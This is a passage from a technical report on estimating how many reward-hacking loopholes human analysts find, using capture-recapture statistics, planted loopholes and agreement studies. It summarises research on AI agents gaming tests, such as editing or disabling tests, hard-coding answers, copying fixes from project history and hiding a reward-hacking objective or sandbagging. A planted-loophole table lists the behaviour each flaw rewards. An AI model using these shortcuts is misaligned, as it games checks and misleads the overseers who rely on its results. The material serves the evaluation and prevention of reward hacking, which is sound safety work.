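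Suppose the evaluator plants S loopholes, and the analysts find s of them and r real loopholes that nobody planted. If both kinds are equally easy to find, the number of unplanted loopholes is r × S/s. A and B together found 10 of the 12 planted loopholes and 4 others, so the estimate is 4 × 12/10 = 4.8 unplanted loopholes. Adding the 12 planted ones gives a total of 16.8. The capture-recapture formula gives the same answer with n₁ = 12, n₂ = 14 and m = 10.

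The estimate is much less reliable with one analyst. B's results alone give an estimate of 2 × 12/7 = 3.4 unplanted loopholes, fewer than the 4 the pair found.

The standard objection, which Briand and colleagues attribute to Musa, is that planted defects are much easier to find than natural ones. If the analysts were half as likely to find an unplanted loophole as a planted one, the estimate of unplanted loopholes would rise from 4.8 to 9.6, and the total would be 21.6. The close agreement between 16.5, 16.1 and 16.8 is therefore weak evidence that any of them is right. The first two figures also come from the same overlap, which is mostly planted loopholes.

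### Shared blind spots make the total too low

Capture-recapture assumes that a loophole found by one analyst is no more likely to be found by the other. In practice some loopholes are obvious and others are obscure, so both analysts tend to find the obvious ones. Caseley and colleagues give an example in which one team lists 30 hazards and a second team lists 20, all of which are also on the first team's list. The formula gives a total of 30, but the overlap could mean either that the first team found everything or that the second team did a cursory job and listed only the easy hazards.

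Suppose a reward has 20 loopholes, and each of two analysts has a 90% chance of finding each of the ten easy ones and a 10% chance of finding each of the ten hard ones. On average, each analyst finds 10 loopholes, and they share 10 × 0.81 + 10 × 0.01 = 8.2. The estimated total is 10 × 10 / 8.2 = 12.2. Together they find 11.8 on average, so the evaluator would conclude that they had found 97% of the loopholes, when the true figure is 59%.

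The size of the error depends on how closely the analysts' chances of success rise and fall together from one loophole to the next. If p₁ and p₂ are their average chances and c is the covariance between them across loopholes, the estimate is roughly

N × p₁p₂ / (p₁p₂ + c)

In the example, p₁ and p₂ are both 0.5 and c is 0.16, so the formula returns 61% of the true total. If c is negative, the estimate is too high. This could happen if one analyst concentrated on the test term of a reward and the other on the call cost, because their lists would overlap very little. The estimate does not include loopholes that neither analyst has any chance of finding.

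Two lists cannot show whether A and B find loopholes independently, because they provide only three counts and the formula uses all three to estimate the total and each analyst's rate of success. In *Sensitivity and Uncertainty Analysis for Two-Stream Capture-Recapture in Epidemiological Surveillance*, Chen instead fixes the unknown quantities at a range of plausible values and reports how the total changes. The evaluator can do this for A and B with an odds ratio, which is A's odds of finding a loophole that B found, divided by A's odds of finding one that B missed. The estimated number of unfound loopholes is 2.5 times this ratio. The estimated total is therefore 16.5 if the ratio is 1, which means independence, 19 if it is 2, and 24 if it is 4.

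Planted loopholes can help the evaluator choose the odds ratio, because the evaluator knows how many of them both analysts missed. Of 12 planted loopholes, A and B both found 5, A alone found 3, B alone found 2, and both missed 2. The odds ratio is 5 × 2 / (3 × 2) = 1.7, which would raise the estimated total to 18.2. Twelve loopholes are far too few to estimate the ratio precisely, but a larger planted set would give the evaluator some basis for choosing it.

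In one of Theodoro's simulations, the other logs lost a fifth more of the actions that one log could not record. The 95% interval then contained the true total only 19% of the time. It was barely wider than before, so an evaluator who looked only at the output would have had no reason to doubt it.

### Estimators for unequal detectability

With more than two analysts, the evaluator can learn something from how often each loophole turns up. If many appear on only one list, there are probably others that appear on none. The statistician Anne Chao developed estimators that use this information. One common form, for k analysts, is

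N = D + ((k − 1)/k) × f₁² / (2f₂)

D is the number of distinct loopholes found, f₁ the number found by exactly one analyst, and f₂ the number found by exactly two. For A and B, the estimated total is 14 + ½ × 64/12 = 16.7. The *jackknife*, another estimator, adds a multiple of f₁ to D. Its simplest version gives 14 + ½ × 8 = 18.

Chao's formula hardly helps with two analysts. In the example with ten easy and ten hard loopholes, it again gives an estimate of 12.2. With four analysts, who would find 13.4 loopholes on average, it gives 16.8. This is still below the true total of 20, and Chao's estimate is best read as a lower bound.

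Briand and colleagues tested several estimators on real inspections in which software professionals at NASA had searched requirements documents for defects. They calculated estimates for every possible group of inspectors. The typical estimate was too low, and no estimator was accurate enough with fewer than four inspectors. With three, even the jackknife had a median error of more than 27%. With four or five, the estimators that allow for easy and hard defects had a median error between 5% and 16%. Chao's estimators came closest on average but were occasionally far too high, so Briand and colleagues preferred the jackknife.

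Wohlin, Runeson and Brantestam also found, in *An Experimental Evaluation of Capture-Recapture in Software Inspections*, that unmet assumptions lead to underestimates. Ahrefors, Thelin and colleagues report in *Capture-recapture in software inspections after 10 years research* that most evaluations recommend the jackknife. None of this research concerned rewards, but there is little reason to expect reward loopholes to vary less in visibility than software defects do.

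An option that takes less effort is to ask the analysts what share of the failures they think they found. El Emam, Laitenberger and Harbich (1999), in *The Application of Subjective Estimates of Effectiveness to Controlling Software Inspections*, had 30 professional engineers inspect code with a checklist and then guess what percentage of the defects they had found. An engineer who found 15 defects and guessed 75% implied a total of 20. The median error of these totals was zero. Individual guesses can still be far off when the median is right, and inspectors of ordinary code probably have more experience to draw on than anyone who analyses rewards.

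### How much more analysts find by adding people

If each analyst has the same chance p of finding any given loophole, and all work independently, the expected share that n analysts find is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

For example, *Context Engineering* calculates that two review tools that each catch 55% of defects will together catch 80%. If the analysts differ in skill, the formula becomes one minus the product of their individual chances of missing a loophole. Analyst A missed a third of the planted loopholes and analyst B missed five twelfths, so the formula predicts that together they would find 86%. They found 10 of 12, or 83%.

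Differences between loopholes are a bigger problem, because the average chance of finding a loophole doesn't show that some are hard to find. The table compares a reward in which every loophole has a 50% chance of being found with the earlier mixture of easy and hard loopholes, which has the same average.

| Analysts | Every loophole at 50% | Half at 90%, half at 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
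| 2 | 75% | 59% |
| 4 | 94% | 67% |
| 10 | 99.9% | 83% |

Finding 95% of the loopholes would take 5 analysts in the uniform case and 22 in the mixed one. If the analysts have no chance of finding some of the loopholes, the share found levels off below 100% however many analysts join.

The chance of finding a weakness can also fall over time, as when one team keeps repeating the same method. *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* (2026) therefore lets that chance, q, change from round to round. The probability that a weakness survives is then at most the product of the (1 − q) terms. If q is 50% in the first round and halves each round after that, the product never falls below about 29%, so the weakness may remain even if the team repeats the method forever.

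### How many planted loopholes an estimate needs

A's recall of 0.67 rests on only 12 planted loopholes. The Wilson interval, which works better for small samples than the textbook formula, shows how uncertain it is:

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the measured recall, n is the number of planted loopholes and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. A's interval runs from 0.39 to 0.86, so A could be missing most of the loopholes or only one in seven. B's interval, from 0.32 to 0.81, overlaps most of A's. Planting more loopholes narrows the interval, but slowly.

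| Planted | Found | 95% interval for recall |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 8 | 0.39 to 0.86 |
| 24 | 16 | 0.47 to 0.82 |
| 48 | 32 | 0.53 to 0.78 |
| 96 | 64 | 0.57 to 0.75 |

An evaluator therefore needs 80 to 100 planted loopholes to estimate recall to within about 10 percentage points. Comparing two analysts or methods can take many more. The evaluator would need nearly 500 loopholes to have an 80% chance of detecting the 8-point gap between A and B at the usual 5% significance level, even if both analysts examined the same ones. Detecting a 25-point gap would take about 50.

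Planting all the loopholes in one reward, rather than spreading them over many, would be a mistake. In *Beyond Single Bugs*, Llama-3.3-70B's recall on C code fell from 94% with one flaw per file to 46% with nine. Human analysts' recall may not fall in the same way, but a reward with 90 planted loopholes would hardly resemble a real one.

The Wilson formula also assumes that the analyst's results on the planted loopholes are independent of each other. Five variants of deleting a test provide less information than five unrelated loopholes, so the true interval is wider than the one the formula gives.

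Exclusions also need care because they can change a result. In a live test of the capture-recapture estimator, Theodoro planned 300 runs, excluded 23 for integrity problems, and found that the estimator's interval contained the true total in 269 of the remaining 277. The Wilson interval for that success rate is 0.944 to 0.985, above the target of 0.90. If the excluded runs count as failures, it is 0.857 to 0.926, and the test no longer shows that the estimator met the target. Discarding planted loopholes that turn out not to work could have the same effect, so evaluators should test each one before the analysts begin.

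## Experiments that plant known loopholes

A loophole that an evaluator plants in a reward belongs in the reference set even if no analyst, accident record or training run ever reveals it. No published experiment appears to have scored human analysts on finding such loopholes, so the design below borrows from experiments in which people searched for flaws planted in documents or trained models, and from testbeds built for AI agents.

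### Building the test

The evaluator starts with a reward that has as few existing flaws as possible, which can take a lot of work to produce. According to *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, the maintainers of SWE-bench Pro, a set of bug-fixing tasks, spent 404 engineer-hours repairing or retiring 480 of its 731 tasks. Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025), in *EvilGenie*, adapted 154 programming problems and found that in nine of them the tests rejected some correct answers or contradicted the problem statement. A language model flagged seven of the nine, and the researchers noticed the other two only when they reviewed what agents had done. OpenAI's Codex agent hard-coded test answers on four of the nine flawed problems but on only one of the other 145.

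A fairly sound version of the coding agent's reward scores the code in a clean copy of the project, adds hidden tests, penalises every command and removes the project's stored history. The evaluator can plant a loophole by undoing one of these repairs. An analyst who read the *SimHack* reward formula would immediately see the weaker check that also earns full reward, so a flaw planted to test people has to look like a plausible mistake. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (Ray, 2026) lists eleven such mistakes and pairs each with a stricter alternative. For example, one maths checker accepts the right number anywhere in the answer, and one code checker accepts printed text as evidence that a function works.

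The planted loopholes should differ in kind and difficulty. A set for the coding agent might include these six. The difficulty ratings are guesses that a pilot study with a few analysts would have to test.

| Planted flaw | Behaviour that it rewards | Likely difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| The tests run in the agent's own copy of the project | Editing a test | Easy, because every list of known hacks has it |
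| Printed text that matches the expected result counts as a pass | Printing the answer without computing it | Moderate |
| Commands that end in an error cost nothing | Making every command end in an error | Moderate, because analysts tend to neglect the call cost |
| The tests never check the project's other files | Breaking another feature to fix the bug | Hard, because the bug really is fixed |
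| The project's stored history contains the fix | Copying the fix | Hard, because the formula is correct |
| Training discards attempts that contain an invalid call | Making an invalid call when about to fail | Hard, because the flaw is outside the reward |

There is some evidence that harmful side effects, as in the fourth row, are hard to recognise. *Finding Side-Effect Loopholes in AppWorld and WorkArena Verifiers* (2026) cites a test in which the AI judge with the highest recall on such mistakes identified them in 24.1% of 232 runs.

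Next, the evaluator confirms that every loophole raises the reward by scripting the behaviour and scoring it under both the flawed and the sound reward. With the third flaw, an agent that fixes the bug in 20 commands receives 1.00 instead of 0.80. The reference solution should get at least as high a score under the flawed reward as under the sound one. Ray ran this kind of comparison on generated answers and found that the flawed maths checker accepted 83% of the wrong ones, while the strict version accepted none.

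One flaw can also mask another. When Ray repaired the code checker one step at a time, rejecting printed text and adding hidden tests removed all the false passes, so the later checks on function names and running time made no further difference. A missing time limit may only make the scorer hang, which gives the agent no reward. The evaluator should therefore test each flaw twice, first as the only flaw in an otherwise sound reward and then with the other flaws present.

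The analysts should not know how many loopholes there are or what kinds to expect. Some of the rewards they examine should be sound, unaltered versions, so they cannot assume that every reward has a loophole. The people who plant the loopholes should not score the findings. The evaluator also sets the matching rule and the time limit in advance, and gives every analyst the same written statement of what the reward is meant to achieve.

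The evaluator should then report recall separately for each kind of loophole. An analyst who finds every flaw in the scoring script and none in the data handling can have the same total as one who finds half of each, but a designer would need to know the difference. These separate figures are much less precise than the total. If the evaluator spreads 90 loopholes evenly over six kinds and an analyst finds 10 of the 15 in one kind, the 95% interval for recall on that kind is 0.42 to 0.85.

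### Teams that searched a trained model

The experiment closest in subject is an auditing game that Marks and colleagues ran in 2025. They trained a language model to pursue and conceal a reward-hacking objective, and four teams tried to discover it. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the teams succeeded.

The game shows that blind searches for a planted flaw are practical, but it provides little evidence about recall. With four teams and one objective, the 95% interval for the success rate runs from 0.30 to 0.95. The teams could also examine a trained model's behaviour, whereas an analyst who reviews a reward before training has only the specification and its environment.

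Using more targets does not solve the problem if there is only one team. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) had a single team of human auditors examine ten models, some of which deliberately performed below their ability. The researchers could not estimate a detection rate, because a team that has learned the answers can't repeat the test. Using several independent analysts and a new set of rewards for each round would avoid this, but would take more resources.

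### Reviewers who read documents with planted defects

Software inspection offers better numbers. In *The empirical investigation of Perspective-Based Reading*, Basili, Green and colleagues (1996) asked professional developers at NASA to find defects in software requirements documents. Like a reward specification, a requirements document states what a system should do before anyone has built or trained it. The researchers planted 29 defects in a document about a bank teller machine, 27 in one about a parking garage, and 15 in each of two documents about flight software. Twelve developers took part in 1994 and 14 others in 1995.

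Each developer worked alone. Earlier experiments, including the work reported in *Comparing detection methods for software requirements inspections* (Porter, Votta and Basili, 1995), had found that review meetings dropped more of the defects individuals had found than they added new ones. To estimate what a team would find, Basili and colleagues combined the individual lists for every possible group of three developers. The table gives the results for the developers' usual reading method. The last column applies the earlier formula for independent analysts, 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, to three reviewers.

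| Year and documents | Average reviewer | Three reviewers combined | Formula's prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1994, teller machine and garage | 21% | 44% | 50% |
| 1994, flight software | 14% | 30% | 35% |
| 1995, teller machine and garage | 25% | 48% | 57% |
| 1995, flight software | 47% | 79% | 85% |

Even experienced professionals missed more than half of the planted defects on average. The combined lists fell 5 to 9 points short of the prediction in every row, probably because some defects were harder to find than others. In 1995, six reviewers applied a new technique to the teller machine document and found 23 different defects between them, and the other six were known only because they were on the planted list.

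The working conditions seem to have mattered a great deal. Between the two runs, the researchers shortened the flight documents, moved the developers from their desks to a classroom and added practice before each document. The average for flight software rose from 14% to 47%, although different people took part. Anyone reporting recall for a reward analysis method would likewise need to give the length of the specification, the time allowed and the analysts' training.

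Scores also varied considerably between reviewers. The published analysis of variance implies a standard deviation of roughly 10 to 12 percentage points in three of the four data sets, and 27 points for flight software in 1995. With a standard deviation of 12 points, an evaluator would need more than 20 analysts in each of two groups to have an 80% chance of detecting a 10-point difference. Choosing the most senior people might not help, since years of experience were only weakly related to scores with the new technique.

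Two details also apply to rewards. The pilot documents contained inconsistencies that the researchers had not planted, and reviewers had no fully correct description to judge the requirements against, so the researchers added a correct description in the second run. Two graders marked each reviewer's list without knowing which technique the reviewer had used. After several rounds of discussion, they revised the list of defects and marked all the 1994 reviews again. An evaluator who plants loopholes should also expect to correct the answer key, and should rescore every analyst after doing so.

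### AI testbeds as answer keys

Researchers have already built AI testbeds with known loopholes, which could save an evaluator much of this work. *BAITBENCH* (Prasad, Anto and colleagues, 2026) has three data-analysis tasks, each with one planted shortcut. In one, the training and test data cover the same users or devices, so an agent can look up a typical value for each instead of learning to predict it. In another, the test set contains near-copies of the training examples. In the third, the labels are coin flips, so an agent can reliably score above 50% only by fitting the public test answers. A hidden test set without the shortcut shows whether an agent used it.

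In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) gave language models an arithmetic puzzle in one file and its test in another. A model can solve the puzzle, change its target number or make the test always pass. The training reward depends on the test alone, but the researchers can calculate the true result exactly. In EvilGenie, agents can read and edit the files that test their code. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (2026) adds two kinds of hack, a hidden solution and readable tests, to a suite of 89 command-line tasks. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* mentions CATCH as an environment where hacking is known by construction.

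Bercovich, Segal and colleagues (2026), in *Terminal Wrench*, collected real loopholes rather than planting them. They told three AI models to look for ways to pass the checks of 1,860 public tasks without solving them as intended. After more than 40,000 trials and a second, more intensive round on 395 candidates, the researchers confirmed that 331 tasks were hackable.

| Testbed | Known loopholes | What the researchers measured |
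|---|---|---|
| *BAITBENCH* | One planted shortcut in each of 3 tasks | How often seven agents used them: 82.5%, 72.5% and 16.3% by task |
| *Countdown-Code* | An editable puzzle and an editable test | Whether training led models to cheat: 2 of 8 did without earlier examples of cheating |
| *EvilGenie* | Readable and editable tests for 154 problems | How often agents cheated, and how well automatic detectors caught them |
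| *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* | Two kinds of planted hack in a suite of 89 tasks | Whether agents used the planted hacks |
| *Terminal Wrench* | Real loopholes in 331 environments | Which exploits models found when told to look, and how well an AI monitor noticed them |

These testbeds measure whether agents exploit loopholes or whether detectors notice them, not whether an analyst would have listed them. BAITBENCH's third shortcut had the lowest reward hacking rate, 16.3%, but it was not well hidden. Agents frequently read the test answers, and the judges counted this as reward hacking only if the submitted solution depended on it. In Countdown-Code, one model that cheated always changed the puzzle's target. Another, which had seen examples of cheating before reinforcement learning, almost always disabled the test. If an evaluator used either model's log as the answer key, an analyst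 would get no credit for finding the other way to cheat.

To measure an analyst's recall with these testbeds, an evaluator would have to provide the scoring code and a statement of the designer's intent, whereas the agents mostly received a task and a workspace. The testbeds would also need more varied loopholes. An analyst who finds the readable tests in one task of Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench will look for them in the next, so 89 tasks with the same two hacks amount to far fewer than 89 independent trials. The evaluator would also have to check findings that are not in the answer key, since the original tasks may contain other hacks.

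Terminal Wrench needs the most conversion. Its 3,632 recorded hacks are individual attempts, which Bercovich and colleagues sort into 11 overlapping categories. The largest, with 2,243 attempts, covers solutions that pass the tests but contain no real logic. This category describes the agent's code rather than the flaw in the reward, so an evaluator would have to work out which repair would stop the attempt in each environment.

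The number of hackable environments also depends on how researchers confirm a hack. *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (2026) reports the same numbers of tasks and hacks as Terminal Wrench, but counts 409 hackable environments instead of 331. Of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0, it counts 47 with a hack that an AI judge confirmed, while Terminal Wrench includes 14. If an analyst reported a loophole in one of the other 33 tasks, the report would be correct only by the first count.

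### Whether planted loopholes are easier to find

Musa objected that planted defects are easier to find than natural ones, and they may also differ in kind. *Evaluating Synthetic Bugs* (Bundt, Fasano and colleagues, 2022) tested this by running eight fuzzers for a total of more than 80 years of computing time. In the three target programs that contained both planted bugs and known real ones, the fuzzers found 155 of the 204 planted bugs and none of the 50 real ones.

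Bundt and colleagues traced the gap to the bugs' locations. The planting software ran each program on a sample input and placed bugs along the path it took, so most were in code that fuzzers reach quickly. Placing them on that path guaranteed that they could cause a crash. In one target, the software put 97 bugs at the edge of the code that earlier inputs had reached, without confirming that any input could trigger them. The fuzzers found one, and nobody can tell whether the other 96 were hard to find or impossible to trigger.

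Reward loopholes present the same dilemma. Confirming that each one earns reward keeps impossible entries out of the answer key, but it also favours behaviours that the evaluator can think of and script. A loophole that earns reward only after a long and unlikely series of actions would rarely be included.

The way an evaluator plants a flaw can affect how often it is found, even when the flaw stays the same. Sheshadri and colleagues trained models to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, then had an AI investigator try to identify them. They taught the behaviours through either documents describing them or example conversations, and also varied how they trained the models not to confess. The investigator could make ten guesses per model, with no penalty for wrong ones. It succeeded 51.3% of the time on the easiest combination of training methods and 22.2% on the hardest.

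It would be reasonable to treat recall on planted loopholes as an optimistic estimate of recall on natural ones until someone measures both. The evidence above doesn't show that people find planted reward loopholes easily. The NASA reviewers missed most of the defects planted in their documents, and a human reader doesn't follow the paths that a fuzzer takes.

Planting can also favour one method over another. *Automated Customized Bug-Benchmark Generation* (2019) warns that when a code analysis tool helps to plant bugs, the bugs inherit its limitations and may bias tests of other such tools. If an evaluator thought of loopholes by going through the HAZOP guide words, analysts who used HAZOP would have an unfair advantage. The planted loopholes should come from several people who use different methods, including some who use none.

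### Reusing loopholes from past training

An evaluator can make planted flaws less artificial by using ones that real rewards once contained. *HyperPUT* (2022) describes a similar approach in software, the Magma benchmark, which puts real bugs from a program's past into its recent versions. Earlier studies of AI training had planted biases or loopholes, which left open whether their results applied to a judge's own flaws. Lyu and colleagues therefore used a judge with flaws that nobody had planted.

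Many known loopholes are available to plant. *Avalon-M1* (2026) describes an AI system trained by reinforcement learning, whose developers made 305 fixes across 114 collections of training environments during the run. Among the public environments, one returned the names of hidden tests in its feedback, another exposed the correct fix through the project's history, and a third left reference solutions on a separate branch. An evaluator could reintroduce each flaw into a sound environment and confirm that exploiting it still earns reward.

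However, analysts may already know such loopholes. Anyone who has read about Avalon-M1 will check the project's history, and a language model used as an analyst may have been trained on the description. The evaluator can move the flaw to a different kind of task, or ask analysts after the test which findings they recognised. A developer's unpublished training records would be a better source, as long as the analysts come from outside the company.

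Reused loopholes also introduce bias, because somebody has already found them. Bundt and colleagues warn that tests built on known bugs may favour small improvements to the methods that found those bugs. Terminal Wrench contains loopholes that three language models found when told to cheat, so a language model would probably do better on it than on loopholes no model has found.

To test the objection, the evaluator can plant both invented and reused loopholes in the same rewards and compare recall on each. The comparison has to exclude reused loopholes that analysts recognise, because familiarity could raise recall on the reused set and hide a real difference in difficulty. If analysts found 60% of the invented loopholes and 30% of the remaining reused ones, the evaluator would have a reason to correct the seeding estimate for unequal difficulty.

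## How far independent analysts agree

An evaluator can learn something about recall without planting any loopholes by having two analysts list the loopholes in the same reward separately. If a real loophole appears on only one list, the other analyst missed it. No published study appears to have compared such lists for a reward, but engineers, hospital staff and usability specialists have run this test on their own methods. Researchers who study reward hacking have also measured how well raters agree about past runs.

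### Safety analyses of the same system

In *On the reliability and validity of safety analysis*, Suokas (1985) had separate analysts study the same object with HAZOP, and did the same with a second method, work safety analysis. Suokas compared their findings on hazards, deviations (events that could lead to an accident) and determining factors (constant weaknesses in safety). For the coding agent, the hazard might be earning reward while the bug remains, the deviation might be rewriting a test, and the determining factor might be having permission to edit the test files.

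Caseley and colleagues summarise figures showing that agreement on hazards under HAZOP reached 100% in only one of three studies. Agreement fell to as low as 50% when the comparison also included deviations and determining factors. Analysts could agree about what might go wrong and still disagree about how it would happen. This matters for reward specification because, to repair a failure such as "the agent earns reward without fixing the bug", a designer needs to know how the agent does it.

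Suokas attributed omissions partly to the search procedures, which are more like heuristics than algorithms, so two people can follow one correctly and still get different results. Experience did not guarantee a more complete search either, since in one case the most experienced analyst found the fewest hazards.

Caseley and colleagues compared hazard lists from two defence contractors. The lists matched much more closely at the end of the project phase than halfway through it.

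| | Mid-point | End |
|---|---|---|
| Contractor 1's hazards | 45 | 40 |
| Contractor 2's hazards | 33 | 41 |
| Shared hazards | 22 | 35 |
| Distinct hazards on either list | 56 | 46 |
| Overlap | 39% | 76% |
| Capture-recapture estimate of the total | 67.5 | 46.9 |

Caseley and colleagues suggest that the analyses had matured. But the contractors cannot have only added hazards they had missed before, because the pooled list shrank from 56 hazards to 46. Some entries must have disappeared or merged. A different safety auditor did the matching at the end and may have accepted looser matches.

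Looser matching could explain a good part of the rise, but not all of it. Even if all 33 of contractor 2's mid-point hazards had matched something on contractor 1's list, the overlap would have been 33/45, or 73%. The second auditor worked without seeing the first auditor's results, which kept the comparison independent but made it impossible to tell how much of the rise came from changes in the lists and how much from changes in the matching. An evaluator who wants to measure progress should have the same person match both rounds.

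Process Improvement Institute, a process-safety consultancy, reports a similar figure. At several sites it had two equivalent expert teams carry out a HAZOP of the same unit, and their findings overlapped by 80%. The figure comes from the firm's summary of its own experiments. It applies to teams with accurate drawings and procedures and the right experts, and a reward analyst may have none of these.

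### Two hospital teams with the same FMEA

The two hospital teams that analysed the same pair of antibiotics agreed far less. *Promoting patient safety using Failure Mode and Effect Analysis (FMEA)* (Shebl, 2010) describes the experiment in full. Each team had seven members, including at least one senior doctor, a nurse and a pharmacist, and met four times for 90 minutes. Both teams had the same two facilitators, ground rules, and start and end points, and their members knew the same hospital guidelines.

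The teams described the process in much the same way, one in 8 main steps and the other in 10. Each then listed 50 possible failures, but only 17 appeared on both lists. Shebl reports this overlap as 17% of the 100 entries, but it is 20% of the 83 distinct failures.

Strict matching is unlikely to explain the low overlap between the teams. Shebl sometimes matched one broad entry with two or more specific ones, and even twice as many matches would have raised the overlap only to 52%. Who was on each team probably mattered more. The team with a laboratory manager made laboratory analysis a separate step, while the team with four pharmacists included two pharmacy reviews.

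If every entry was a real failure and the teams searched independently, the capture-recapture formula gives a total of 50 × 50 / 17, or about 147 failures. Each team would then have found roughly a third of them, and the two together 56%.

### The evaluator effect in usability testing

Usability specialists, who have studied this kind of disagreement more than anyone else, call it the evaluator effect. *The evaluator effect* (Hertzum and Jacobsen, 2003) reviewed eleven studies in which several evaluators assessed the same system with the same method. The average overlap between two evaluators' lists of problems ranged from 5% to 65%. The effect appeared among novice and experienced evaluators, and for severe and cosmetic problems. It appeared even in cognitive walkthroughs, a strict procedure in which the evaluator asks set questions at each step of a task, much as a HAZOP team does.

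In *How Large Is the Evaluator Effect in Usability Testing?*, Sauro collected 33 figures for the overlap between evaluators' lists of usability problems and found a median of 27%. In the study with the lowest figure, four teams reported 162 problems with a calendar program, and only one appeared on all four lists. The median was 59% when evaluators watched the same users attempt the same tasks.

That higher figure fell when later data were added. In *What you get is what you see*, Hertzum, Molich and Jacobsen (2014) had 19 experienced professionals analyse recorded sessions in two groups. On average, each person reported about a third of the problems that their group found. Even for problems that at least one person rated critical or serious, the average was only 50% in one group and 40% in the other. In *Is What You See What You Get?*, Sauro, Atkins and colleagues added these two groups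 to the earlier studies, which lowered the average overlap for evaluators who watched the same sessions to 48%.

Sauro and colleagues also ran their own test, in which four evaluators watched 16 recordings of people booking a flight. Together the evaluators found 38 problems, of which 47% were found by only one evaluator and 18% by all four. *The evaluator effect in usability studies* (Jacobsen, Hertzum and John, 1998) had reported almost the same proportions among 93 problems, with 46% found by only one evaluator and 20% by all four.

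Reward analysts have a harder task than these evaluators, because the behaviour they are looking for has not happened yet. Experts who inspect an interface without watching anyone use it are a closer comparison. In one experiment on Sauro's list, teams of such experts had an average overlap of 10.5%, compared with 17% for teams that tested the interface with users.

These percentages also depend on how people decide whether two descriptions refer to the same problem. Only one of the studies that Sauro reviewed defined its criteria for this matching, and Hornbæk and Frøkjær concluded from their own experiment that matching is a major factor in the evaluator effect. Some of the spread between 4% and 75% therefore comes from differences in how people compared the lists.

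| Analysts | Average overlap of two lists | Average share of the pooled list that one analyst or team found |
|---|---|---|
| 2 defence contractors, mid-point | 39% | 70% |
| 2 defence contractors, end | 76% | 88% |
| 2 hospital teams | 20% | 60% |
| 4 usability evaluators, flight booking | 41% | 51% |
| 9 usability professionals, moderated sessions | 31% | 33% |

The last column shows the ratio that Suokas called reliability, which falls as more analysts take part. It can't go below 50% with two analysts, but it could be as low as 11% with nine. The hospital teams' 60% is therefore a poor result, although it is the third highest in the column.

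### Agreement on how serious a failure is

Analysts who find the same failure often disagree about its importance. The two hospital teams gave different risk scores to all 17 failures that they both found. One team scored a dose given at the wrong time at 100, and the other scored it at 576. The scores for all 50 failures totaled 3,589 for one team and 11,585 for the other.

If the hospital had decided to act on every score of 168 or more, it would have addressed 3 failures from one team's list and 34 from the other's. No failure appeared in both teams' top five. Much of the gap between the teams' scores came from their ratings of how likely each failure was to escape detection. Without those ratings, the totals still differed significantly, at 1,238 and 2,056.

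Analysts in other fields also disagree about severity. The defence contractors gave the same severity to 23 of their 35 shared hazards, but for two hazards one contractor chose "negligible" and the other "catastrophic". Differences between the designs explained most of the large gaps. For example, one contractor used more toxic materials. Usability professionals disagreed even though they watched the same recordings. Hertzum and colleagues report that, among problems found by several people, 24% in one group and 30% in the other were rated critical by one person and minor by another.

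The choice of method can also change the ranking of risks. In a European project described by Lauridsen, Kozine and colleagues (2002), seven teams analysed the risks of the same ammonia storage facility. Teams that estimated probabilities could rank the hazardous scenarios differently from teams that used deterministic methods. A designer with two risk rankings of the same reward should expect similar conflicts, and should probably settle them by testing how much reward each loophole gives.

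### Labels for reward hacking

Agreement is much higher when raters look at a finished run and decide whether the agent cheated. Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) released 173,561 labelled runs of a coding model in *HACKTRACE*. An AI judge, GPT-5.4, labelled most of them and a fixed rule labelled the rest. A person who had not seen the labels then reviewed 305 runs, using a language model to help read the code. The person's judgement of whether the agent had taken a shortcut matched the label in 97.0% of these runs, but their choice of exact category matched in only 78.5%.

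Most disagreements about category were between hard-coding an answer and special-casing an input, or between bypassing the evaluation and tampering with the tests. Five of the nine disagreements about cheating were also more about definitions than facts: the agent had edited the test file, and the person did not count the edit as a shortcut.

*ATBench* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2026), a related dataset of 1,000 AI agent runs, has the same pattern. About half the runs are unsafe, though not necessarily because of reward hacking. When reviewers audited the labels, they changed only 5 verdicts of safe or unsafe but corrected 165 of the finer labels. In a separate test, three people labelled 50 unsafe runs. Their labels matched the final ones 84.7% of the time for the source of the risk, 84.7% for the resulting harm, and only 67.3% for the type of failure.

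An evaluator who matches findings by mechanism will run into these disputes. Matching by repair avoids some of them. For example, hard-coded answers and special-cased inputs are easy to confuse, but hidden tests with other inputs would stop both from earning reward.

Several studies report kappa as well as raw agreement.

| Question | Raters | Agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did the model hack the reward, or put the hack into words? | Two people | 93% | 0.85 |
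| The same question | AI judges and the two people | 88% | 0.76 |
| Did the agent take a shortcut? | One person with AI help, and the mostly AI-made labels | 97.0% | 0.94 |
| The same question | A second AI model, and the mostly AI-made labels | 95.9% | 0.90 |
| Was the reasoning behind a hack deceptive? | One person and GPT-5.5 | 87.3% | 0.70 |

The first two rows come from *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible* (Biddulph and Carroll, 2026). They are the only rows that compare people with each other and with AI judges on the same labels. The people agreed with each other slightly more than the AI judges agreed with them. Each person supplied only 120 labels, so the 95% interval for agreement between people runs from about 87% to 97%, and the true gap could be very small.

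The highest kappa in the table, 0.94, measures agreement between a reviewer who used a language model to interpret the code and labels that another language model had mostly produced. If both models misread a piece of code in the same way, the reviewer could have adopted the mistake.

The last row is from *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*. Its agreement is close to that of the AI judges in the second row, but its kappa is lower. This is partly because the person labeled only 24% of the hacks deceptive, which raises the agreement expected by chance. GPT-5.5 was more likely than the person to label a hack deceptive, and did so for 35% of the full set.

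High agreement on labels suggests that people and models can check findings consistently once somebody has written and run them. These figures don't measure how much two analysts' lists of predicted loopholes would overlap, because the raters all answered a fixed question about the same run, whereas an analyst has to think of the behaviour first.

### Unreliable analysts or complementary ones

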